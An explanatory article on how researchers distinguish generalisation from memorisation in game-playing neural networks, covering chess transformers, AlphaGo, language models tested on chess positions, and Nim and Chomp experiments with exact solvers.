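# How researchers explain why game-playing neural networks handle positions they have never seen

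## What does it mean to generalise to an unseen position, and what would explain it?

A game-playing neural network is a program that takes a position in a board game, such as chess, Go or Othello, and computes a move or a forecast of the result. How it plays depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. In almost every game the network soon meets positions that were not among those examples, and it often plays them well. This is generalisation, as distinct from recall, or memorisation, in which the network plays a position well because that position, or its answer, was in the training data. Researchers want to know how generalisation works and on which new positions it will fail.

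### Networks and search

A policy network takes a chess position and assigns a probability to each move. A value network takes a position and predicts the result of the game. A program can also use a value network to choose moves, by running it on the position after each legal move and picking the move with the worst predicted result for the opponent.

Both kinds consist of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes on the results, which are called its activations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network with 16 layers and about 270 million weights. It is a transformer, the design also used in language models, and each layer produces a grid of 79 by 1,024 activations for a single position.

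Strong chess programs usually combine the network with search, in which a program outside the network tries a move, then the replies to it, then the answers to those, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Many systems, including DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero, learn by self-play, meaning from games they play against themselves. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained their transformer on 10 million human games, using Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search, to score every legal move.

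Ruoss and colleagues entered several of these systems in one tournament, with and without search. The figures are Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 440 to 480 points to what the value network achieves alone, so it can hide many of the network's errors. The network's own output still needs explaining. It is already strong, since the transformer reached 2299 in the same tournament without search. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Eric Jang* that he had always found it mysterious how ten layers could stand in for such a deep search.

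### Why recall cannot be the whole answer

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered a machine that works by recall alone. It would hold a "dictionary" of every position with the correct move beside it. He rejected the design after a rough count of the entries:

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶) ≈ 10^43

The numerator counts the ways to arrange 32 pieces and 32 empty squares on the board. The divisors remove duplicates that differ only by swaps among the empty squares, among each side's eight pawns, or within the six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The figure is crude because it includes arrangements that no game could reach and leaves out every position that follows a capture.

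Ruoss and colleagues had 527,633,465 chess positions labelled with a best move, or roughly 5 in every 10^35 possible positions.

The comparison somewhat overstates the network's achievement, because players who are trying to win would never produce most of those 10^43 arrangements, and they repeat some positions often, especially in openings. When Ruoss and colleagues took 1,000 new games from a different month, 14.7% of the positions were already in the training set, mostly from the first moves. But the rate at which games add new positions falls only slightly as the dataset grows. With duplicates removed, 10,000 games yield about 59 distinct positions per game, and 10 million games still yield about 53 per game.

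Ruoss and colleagues conclude that this rules out memorisation, and suggest that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They are right that the network cannot be looking up the 85% of test positions that it never saw in training. But a position counts as new even if it differs from a training position by the placement of a single pawn, and the answer for the training position may work just as well for the new one. They infer the similarity to Stockfish from the network's strong play, which alone does not show what computation produces it.

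The distinction between recall and generalisation is far older than these networks. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how he tried both on the same game and where each failed. His "rote learning" program saved positions on magnetic tape, each with the score a search had computed for it. When a later three-move search reached a saved position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement would take at least twenty times as many positions.

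The other program saved no positions. It scored each board by a weighted sum of 16 measured properties, chosen from a list of 38, with the piece count added separately. As it played, it compared the score it had given a position with the score that look-ahead returned a move later, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. After 28 games it played a good middle game but weak openings, almost the reverse of the rote-learning program. It had also not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, which requires a specialised technique. Samuel thought that rote learning helps most with such techniques and with moves whose results come late, while generalisation helps most when there are very many possible combinations.

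### What there is to explain

"Playing well" covers several abilities, and a network can have one without another. It can apparently pick good moves from the legal ones without having learned to rule out illegal ones. Ruoss and colleagues trained some networks to predict Stockfish's best move, and these chose a legal move on 99.5% of ordinary test positions. They trained others to predict a score for each legal move. When the researchers let one of these choose among all conceivable moves, its top choice was legal on 0.5% of positions, because training had never adjusted its outputs for illegal moves. In normal play, a separate program removes the illegal moves. With those removed, the score-predicting network played better than the move-predicting one, solving 83.3% of a set of puzzles against 65.7%. The researchers think this is largely because it had about thirty times as much training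 data.

A network can also choose legal moves in unfamiliar positions without choosing good ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar network on boards with up to 15 white knights. It chose legal moves 90.2% of the time and matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time. The 2.0% figure exaggerates the weakness, since many moves should win with so many extra pieces. Still, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time.

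Failures also need explaining, and some can be predicted without looking inside the network. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes plays indecisively in overwhelmingly won positions and fails to win. This happens because its training labels gave every forced mate the same score of 100%, so mate in three and mate in five look equally good and the network may switch between plans from move to move. It also cannot detect draws by threefold repetition, because its input shows the current board and almost nothing of the game's history. The occasional tactical blunders that a chess master noticed in its games cannot be predicted this way, because neither the labels nor the input format identifies the positions where they occur.

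### Three levels of explanation

The simplest explanation for a network playing a new position well is that the position resembles some of its training positions, and the network gives roughly the answer that suited those. Samuel's rote program had a primitive form of this built in. It turned every board round so that Black was to move, and it could reflect boards that held only kings, so one saved position served for several that looked different. If resemblance is the explanation, the network should play well close to its training data and worse further away, but this depends on how "close" is defined. Counting the squares that differ is not an adequate measure, because moving one pawn one square can turn a won game into a drawn one.

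A more ambitious explanation is that new positions share internal features with familiar ones. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable property, such as an exposed king, and a new position may be a new combination of features that were each common in training. Shannon's hand-written scoring formula shows that a few properties are enough to assign a score to any chess position. It adds up the pieces on each side, with a queen worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and mobility. Shannon also pointed out that the score is wrong in the middle of a queen exchange, when White has captured and Black is about to recapture, because the formula puts White a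 queen ahead. Anyone who knows the terms can construct as many failures of this type as they like.

The most demanding explanation is that the network has learned a procedure, a series of steps that it carries out whatever the position. Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles, has an exact procedure for telling who can win. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. The player to move can force a win unless every column contains an even number of ones. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 give 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move cannot force a win. The rule also works for piles that nobody has ever set out. For chess, the natural candidate is look-ahead, meaning computation inside the network that represents future moves, as distinct from search by an outside program. A network with a fixed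 number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps, so if it relies on look-ahead, one would expect it to fail more often when the winning line is long.

More than one of these explanations can be true at the same time, since a procedure needs features to work on. All of them imply good play on positions near the training data. To be worth having, an explanation should let a researcher name, before running the network, new positions that it will play well and new positions that it will play badly, and be right more often than someone who knows only the network's average accuracy. The explanation of the dithering in won positions meets this standard for a small class of cases. For most of what a network does well or badly, researchers can't derive such an explanation from the training setup alone.

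### Why general learning theory does not settle it

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on examples carries over to new cases, and it might seem to have an answer ready. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the classical version. It assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, D. In chess terms, let X be a position, Y the right move and h the network. The true risk is then

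L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y],

the probability of a wrong move on a position drawn from D. The empirical error is the share of wrong moves on the training sample. Theorems limit the gap between the two, provided that the class of functions open to the training procedure has a limited capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit any set of labels whatever. The smaller the capacity and the larger the sample, the tighter the limit.

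Large networks have too much capacity for capacity-based bounds to explain how they generalise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on images with random labels. A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, the same design again fitted its training data perfectly, but scored 85.75% on the test. Both networks have the same capacity, so a bound that depends only on capacity must allow for the first network's failure, which makes it too loose to explain the second network's success. The chess transformer is a milder case, with fewer weights than training positions and no sign of overfitting on the full data, but we still can't tell from its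 size alone which function it learned.

Newer theories propose that, among all the functions that fit the data perfectly, training tends to find simple ones, such as those with small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. No theorem links the simplicity of a single function to success on new data in the same way, so the assumption that simple functions do well on new data still needs an argument.

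Even a tight bound would not settle the question about particular positions, because risk is an average. A network that errs on 1% of positions has the same L_D whether its errors are scattered at random or cover every position with a certain pawn structure. The average also mixes recall with generalisation, because D can produce positions that were in the training data, so familiar openings in a chess test set improve the score. The guarantee does not cover out-of-distribution positions, which are of a kind that the training data never or almost never contains, because it assumes that training and test positions come from the same distribution.

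### The sceptical view

A network's skill may have no satisfying explanation. It could be a mass of special cases, each good for a small family of positions, with no description much shorter than the weights themselves. Early work on chess and checkers makes this somewhat plausible. Shannon doubted that chess would ever have a simple exact evaluation, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated, and he thought one could probably find a counterexample to any principle of play. Samuel could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts appeared to use, and a few of his program's terms, such as a measure of how the pieces spread about one diagonal, matched nothing in checkers lore. Researchers have since found signs of many special-case rules inside a network trained on Othello.

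Shannon's doubts are about chess itself, though, and a game with no short exact rule may still have short approximate ones that work, as his own formula does in quiet positions. The transformer's 270 million weights have to produce sensible moves in practically every new game, so any special-case rules they encode must each apply to a great many positions. There could still be far more rules than anyone could read. But a patchwork of rules should fail where no rule applies or where two conflict, and a researcher who had catalogued even part of it could name some of those positions in advance.

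## How can a test tell generalisation from recall?

The usual test compares a network's errors on its training positions with its errors on positions held out of training. If the network does much better on the training positions, part of its skill is recall. DeepMind found a clear case of this while building AlphaGo, which it published in 2016.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete games between human players. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, but they all carry the same label, the game's winner. The network could therefore do well in training by recognising each game and recalling its result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on held-out ones. To prevent this, DeepMind had AlphaGo's policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, so that no two training positions shared a game.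 This nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on held-out ones.

The comparison works only if all the positions from a game go into the same set, either training or test. If positions are split at random, almost every test position has neighbours from the same game in the training set, labelled with the same result, and a network that has memorised the results will pass. The danger is smaller for a policy network, because each position has its own label, the move the player chose there.

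### Counting the overlap

Ruoss and colleagues gave every position its own Stockfish score, so recognising the game a position came from helps little in predicting its score. The network could still recall scores for the 14.7% of test boards that also occur in the training set. The researchers kept these boards because removing them would have made the test less like real chess. They also used a second test of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a board in the training set.

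Counting the test positions that also appear in the training data limits how much of a score exact recall could explain. The largest transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Even if it solved every overlapping puzzle from memory, it must have solved at least 95.3% of the others. The limit is less useful for the ordinary test positions, where recall could account for up to 14.7 percentage points of any score.

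Repetition within the training set also matters. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate boards before training, so the network saw popular openings no more often than other positions. When they trained a smaller network on boards in their natural proportions, its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They suspect that it saw too little variety.

All these counts treat a near-copy as a new position. An experiment in Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) makes it easier to judge how much near-copies can help a network. Tang trained a language model with 25 million weights on 13.3 million positions from puzzles on Lichess, an online chess server, each paired with its best move. He held out 1,000 puzzles from each theme, such as forks or pins, and checked that none of the test positions occurred in training. On a set of mate puzzles, the model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions.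 ChessGPT, a language model about 120 times larger that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess, found one in 27.9%.

Tang attributes the small model's success to pattern matching and argues that puzzle scores are poor evidence of understanding. The model had not seen the held-out puzzles, so solving them is generalisation, but only to similar positions, because millions of training positions came from the same source and used the same tactical themes. Tang also trained a version on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, and this version found the right move in only 2.2% of puzzle positions. It had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from, which could explain the failure by itself, so the result doesn't show that puzzle skill comes only from puzzles.

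### Withholding a whole kind of position

A harder test is to train the network without any positions of one kind, then give it positions of that kind. Researchers have done this in Othello by choosing one of the four possible first moves and leaving out every game that begins with it. Mészáros and colleagues did it in chess with pawn promotion, in which a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen.

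Mészáros and colleagues took the dataset of Ruoss and colleagues and removed every board with a visible sign of promotion, meaning that a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards made up 0.43% of the data. (The paper reports about 2.5 million of them, but the dataset shrank by 2.24 million, which fits the percentage better.) They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights on the remaining boards to choose Stockfish's best move. The filter can't catch every promotion. If a player loses the queen and later promotes a pawn to a new one, the board looks normal and stays in the dataset, so the network still saw some promoted pieces in training.

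The table gives its results on two ordinary sets and six unusual ones. Each set has 1,000 boards, except for the set of 959 starting positions from Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank.

| Positions | Legal move (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 |
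| Puzzles with signs of promotion | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Game positions with surplus pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The legality column is the strongest evidence for generalisation here. The network chose among 1,968 conceivable moves, and no outside program removed the illegal ones. It still picked a legal move nine times out of ten on boards crowded with knights, which are unlike anything in its training data. Remembering boards would not help it there, but learning rules such as "a knight on this square can go to those squares" would.

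The network made four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles, and each time it moved a pinned piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 cases, so the network went wrong in about 1% of those and nowhere else. A pin depends on the relation between three pieces that may be far apart, while whether a knight can reach a square depends on little more than where the knight stands and what is on the target square. A researcher can partly predict where the network will fail, since illegal moves should occur in positions with pins, though rarely even there.

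### What agreement with Stockfish measures

Move quality is harder to judge from the table, because the score counts any move other than Stockfish's as a miss, even one that is just as good. The network scores 67.7% on unusual puzzles and about 30% on unusual game positions, though both contain the same signs of promotion. Lichess selects puzzles in which every move but one makes the position considerably worse, so a good move in a puzzle is almost certainly Stockfish's move. A game position may have several equally good moves, so the lower score there doesn't necessarily mean that the network chose worse moves.

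Mészáros and colleagues also compared Stockfish with itself, which shows how large this effect is. Stockfish 17, searching 20 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately), found the official solution to 99.2% of the unusual puzzles. On 100 ordinary game positions, it matched the dataset's labels, which an older version had produced with less time, only 63 times. Two very strong players therefore agree only about 63% of the time on ordinary positions, and the transformer's 56.3% is close to that. Its 67.7% on the unusual puzzles is far below Stockfish's 99.2%. The puzzles make the network look better than the other unusual boards do, but they are also the only boards in the table where a mismatch is nearly always a mistake.

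The boards with surplus pieces have no such ceiling to compare with. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, so a score of 30% could mean bad play or just several good moves to choose from. A game small enough for an exact solver would remove this doubt, because the solver can mark every move as right or wrong.

A more lenient score doesn't always help distinguish generalisation from recall. In the Chess960 starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. But at most 20 moves are legal in these positions, and the network and Stockfish both rarely move a pawn one square, which leaves about 12. Picking at random from those 12 could score up to 83%. The moves themselves are better evidence, since the network advanced the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28%. This looks like a habit from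 ordinary openings that depends little on where the pieces now stand.

### New starting positions and a new goal

Testing a network on complete games avoids the problem that a position can have several good moves, because only the result counts. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it took 61% of the points and came third of six. In Chess960 it took 36% and came fifth, even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides of each game, so the network never had to handle the shuffled opening.

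The difference nearly disappeared on Lichess, where the network played people and other programs. It did better than 48.5% of players in fast standard games and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose strength in Chess960 because they too rely on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any position. This is plausible, but the mix of opponents also changed, as people were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and there were only 100 games of each kind. The tournament is the better evidence, and it shows a real loss of strength. Researchers can also use Chess960 positions to check whether concepts they find inside a network still apply when memorised openings no longer help.

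The researchers also tried Horde, a variant with a new goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. White still has to checkmate. The network took 15% of the points and came last, behind five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that knows the variant's rules. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (Mészáros and colleagues credit it with 76 wins as Black, but in their own table of results 76 is the total for both colours.)

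The researchers take the network's better record as Black as a sign that it can partly adapt to a new objective, but the results give little support for this. Black won 61% of the games when the Fairy-Stockfish versions played each other, so it seems to be the easier side at this level. A network that learned to win material in ordinary chess will also capture pawns in Horde. It has little way to detect that the goal has changed, since its input describes the board but not which variant is being played.

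The version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has a more cautious title, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. It describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited, which is a fair reading of the results.

### Grading positions when the training data is secret

Withholding positions requires control over the training data. For commercial language models only the company has that, and outsiders can't even check for overlap. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got around this by estimating how familiar a position is likely to be. They made three sets of 500 positions:

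- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million master games. All of them come from well-known openings, which books and websites discuss at length.
- Near positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game. None of them is in the database, but the pawns and pieces still stand roughly where they would in a real opening.
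- Random positions come from scattering the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board.

They gave each model the position as a line of text and asked for the best move. To grade the answers they used centipawn loss, which measures how much a move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. If *b* is Stockfish's evaluation before the move and *a* its evaluation afterwards, both from the mover's side, then

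loss = min(max(0, *b* − *a*), 1000).

A move with a loss under 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one with a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as losing by checkmate. Unlike agreement with Stockfish, this measure doesn't penalise a model for choosing a different move of equal value.

The GPT answers are from September and October 2025, and the Gemini and Claude answers are from March 2026. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings unless the table lists a different setting. For comparison, the researchers tested Leela Chess Zero with two seconds of search per position.

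| Model (release) | Average loss: familiar / near / random | Illegal moves (%): familiar / near / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 648 / 893 / 989 | 62.8 / 82.4 / 95.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 175 / 514 / 849 | 14.4 / 28.0 / 67.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 56 / 441 / 838 | 3.0 / 21.0 / 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 / 70 / 287 | 0 / 0 / 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 14 / 207 / 729 | 0.2 / 8.2 / 51.6 |
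| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 / 434 / 830 | 2.2 / 17.0 / 72.0 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 4 / 18 / 54 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The GPT rows use the moves that the models gave in a second notation, for which Pleiss and colleagues report the full breakdown. The main results show the same pattern. Leela's middle figure is derived from its overall average of 25.1.

Every model does worse as positions go from familiar to random. Newer GPT models improved mainly on familiar positions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, average loss in the main results fell by 70% on familiar positions but only 6% on random ones. When the researchers excluded illegal moves and measured only the quality of legal ones, no GPT model without extended reasoning did better on random positions than a player who picks legal moves at random.

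Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves includes 200 random positions where it wrote out its thinking, against instructions, and hit the researchers' length limit. Without those cut-off answers, the rate is 54.3%, still far above its 2.2% on familiar positions. Leela's perfect legality is irrelevant to this comparison because, as Ruoss and colleagues point out, a separate program supplies its legal moves too.

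### Novel or merely difficult?

Random boards differ from opening positions in more than familiarity. They have about 25 points of material per side, by the piece values Shannon used, compared with 39 in opening positions, and the number of legal moves varies far more. The kings can be anywhere, often in the open, and the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the near positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A model could therefore do worse on random boards because they are new to it or because they are hard for anyone.

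The ratio of a language model's loss on random boards to its loss on familiar ones can't by itself show that the model depends on recall. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had an average loss about 16 times higher on random boards, but Leela's was about 14 times higher, even though Leela learned by self-play, never saw a human game, and has no opening commentary to recall. Leela isn't a clean measure of difficulty either, because its self-play games begin from the normal starting position and random boards are unfamiliar to it too.

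The same problem affects what Pleiss and colleagues conclude about reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's ratio rose from 16 to 25, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve what it already knows. The ratio rose because its denominator, the loss on familiar positions, fell almost to zero. In absolute terms, loss fell most on random boards. The largest relative gain, an 85% reduction in loss, came on near positions, which aren't in the database of master games, so retrieval of stored answers is an odd explanation for it.

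Pleiss and colleagues are aware of the confound and rest their case mainly on illegal moves. They argue that because the rules are the same on every board, a player who has mastered them should play more slowly in a strange position but make no more illegal moves than usual. Checks weaken this argument because they make most normally legal moves illegal. A player in check has to find the attacker, then capture it, block it or move the king to safety. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards occurred in positions with a check.

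Checks explain almost all the illegal moves made by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the best language model in the study. It made an illegal move in 21.9% of random positions with a check, in 0.9% of those without one, and in no near positions. Knowing how unfamiliar a position is adds little to predicting its illegal moves. Unfamiliarity seems to matter more for the weaker models. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% on near positions to 51.7% on random ones, so unfamiliarity probably does hurt it, although the positions differ in other ways too.

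The cleanest way to separate novelty from difficulty would be to train two networks that differ only in whether their training data included a certain kind of position, then test both on the same boards. Because the boards would be equally hard for both networks, any difference in results would come from novelty. Mészáros and colleagues trained one of the two networks, the one without the promotion boards. Training an identical network on the full dataset would show how much of the fall from 56% to 30% agreement is due to the missing data. Outsiders can't do this with commercial language models. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a weaker substitute, comparing rare positions with common ones that have the same material and number of legal moves.

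### The same position under different rules

Another option is to change the rules but keep the board, pieces and notation, so that a model with strong habits from ordinary chess may follow them by mistake. Co and Konuganti did this in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, using a variant in which every capture also blows up the pieces on neighbouring squares. They chose 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones, in which the best move under the normal rules is a severe blunder under the atomic rules. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to play each position under both sets of rules.

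On average, the models gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under the atomic rules as under the normal ones. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models were clearly using the rules they were given, since their play collapsed when the researchers left the rules out of the prompt. But they didn't use them consistently. In some of the written reasoning, a model correctly worked out that a capture would be disastrous under the atomic rules and then played it anyway.

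This design removes the differences in material, checks and king safety that complicate the comparison of random boards with openings, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Atomic games can end in a single explosion, so a misjudgement of the same size may do more damage there than in ordinary chess. It would help to know how much a player trained only on atomic chess loses in the same positions.

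The choice of positions also affects what the ratios mean. The effect was hidden when Co and Konuganti ran the comparison on unfiltered positions. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, they therefore present the filter as a way to measure the worst case, not average play. The filter requires only a guess about the model's habits and an engine that can tell where those habits lead to a blunder. That was enough to find positions where these two models would play badly, without access to their weights or training data.

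## What do games with known answers show?

Stockfish's evaluations are estimates, so researchers who rely on them can't always tell a mistake from an equally good alternative. They can with an exact solver, a program or table that gives the provably correct result of a position when both sides play perfectly. In chess, this result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines a blunder as a move that changes this result, for example by turning a forced win into a draw. A move that only delays a forced win isn't a blunder by this definition.

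With a solver, researchers can test a network on every position of a small game and sort its errors by type, such as missed wins and lost draws, or errors in short wins and errors in long ones. But a solver can't show whether the network saw a position in training, so researchers need held-out positions or some knowledge of the training data to tell generalisation from recall.

### Nim and its rule

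In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Who can win depends on the nim-sum, which is the exclusive-or of the pile sizes. In binary, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column where the pile sizes have an odd number of ones, and a 0 in the others. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the nim-sum is 0.

3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 6 = 011 ⊕ 101 ⊕ 110 = 000

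3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 7 = 011 ⊕ 101 ⊕ 111 = 001

Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are therefore lost for the player to move. With piles of 3, 5 and 7, the player to move can win by taking one match from any pile, because the possible results (2, 5, 7; 3, 4, 7; and 3, 5, 6) all have a nim-sum of 0. The opponent then has to change exactly one pile, which alters at least one column and makes the nim-sum nonzero. The first player can always bring it back to 0.

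The same fact makes learning by resemblance fail, because every position that differs from a lost one in a single pile is won. In a game that starts with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each position has 25 neighbours that differ from it in the size of one pile. All 25 are won if the position is lost, and at most five are lost if it is won, since each pile has at most one size that balances the others. A program that classified positions by a majority vote of their neighbours would therefore label every position as won.

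This program would judge 90% of positions correctly. The first four piles have 384 possible combinations of sizes, and exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth pile balances each combination, so 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. The program would get all of them wrong. It would also be useless for choosing moves, because a winning move leaves the opponent in a lost position.

### What self-play learns about Nim

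Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on this five-pile board and on two larger ones. The network read the board as a string, with a 1 for each remaining match and a 0 for each match taken. During self-play, the program chose its moves with a search of 50 to 100 simulations, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates the position at its end. Zhou and Riis used the nim-sum to check the network's own outputs. The last column below gives the share of all positions that are won, calculated from the nim-sum rule.

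| Starting piles | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| the same and 11 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| the same and 13 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Similarly, the policy network was much better than random at picking a winning move with five piles, but hardly better with seven.

Zhou and Riis present the 90% accuracy on a small board as a success, but a network that had learned nothing could score as high by giving the same answer for every position. Their network had learned something, since it correctly judged that the best first move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Measuring how much it had learned would require separate accuracy figures for won and lost positions, and they report only the total. On the larger boards, they tested 10,000 random positions. If these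 were typical, the networks were less accurate than they would have been by always giving the same answer.

Individual positions show how narrow the five-pile network's skill was. At the start of the game, its policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes all nine matches from the last pile. With two fewer matches, in piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last pile, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. Search couldn't correct the error because it favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability. It spent only about nine of more than four million simulations on the winning move, even though the value network correctly rated the policy's choice as losing.

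Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. A champion can steer each game towards positions it knows. Zhou and Riis rated their networks through matches against earlier versions of the same program. The ratings rose on all three boards, though with seven piles they levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. By then the seven-pile network still judged positions no better than chance, so beating earlier versions did not show that it could handle unseen positions.

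### Why parity is hard to learn

Their explanation is that Nim depends on parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. For a string x of n bits,

P(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2.

The nim-sum is the parity of each binary column. Parity gives no partial clues, since changing any single bit reverses the answer. If a player can't see the fifth pile on the smallest board, the other four don't help them judge who is winning, because whatever the sizes of those four, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the hidden pile makes the position lost. In chess, a player who sees only part of the board can usually still make a useful guess from the visible pieces. Training depends on partial clues like these because it improves a network in small steps.

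Self-play makes the problem worse because it labels every position with the winner of the game it came from, and many of those labels are wrong early in training, when both sides play badly. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network learning parity no better than chance.

They ran two further experiments on the five-pile board to test the explanation. The first replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the policy network. Self-play on this board therefore produces good enough targets for a learner that relies on recall, and the network did worse because it has to generalise. This doesn't establish what goes wrong with seven piles, where a table would need entries for 645,120 positions.

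In the second experiment, Zhou and Riis gave each player separate piles. The best strategy is then to take one match per turn, and the network found it within ten rounds. They take this as evidence that parity is the main obstacle. But this strategy is almost the simplest possible and is the same in every position, so the network's success would fit many other explanations too. A fairer comparison would be a game without parity whose best move varies between positions as much as it does in Nim.

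The parity account helped the researchers find a weakness in a much stronger network, Leela Chess Zero. They set up a chess endgame in which the pawn moves on one side of the board work like a small game of Nim, with piles of three and two. Leela's policy gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and only 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network judged both moves correctly, and search found the winning move after three positions. The evidence is weak because it comes from one composed position.

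### What help from a solver repairs

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) asked whether a better training signal would close the gap. They used Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and the player who has to take the top-left square loses.

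In Chomp, as in Nim, both players have the same moves available. Every position in such a game has a Grundy number,

g(s) = mex{g(s′) : s′ is reachable from s in one move},

where mex means the smallest non-negative integer missing from the set. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is 0. In Nim the Grundy number is simply the nim-sum. Chomp has no known formula as short, so Kong and colleagues computed its Grundy numbers by working through the positions.

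Ordinary AlphaZero training seemed to find a winning strategy for Chomp on square boards. In the 9×9 and 10×10 games that Kong and colleagues printed, the first player took the square diagonally next to the corner, which left an L made of one row and one column of equal length. It then copied each of its opponent's moves on the other arm of the L until the opponent had to take the corner and lost. This strategy always wins, but every position after the first move is L-shaped, so these games don't show how the network would play other positions.

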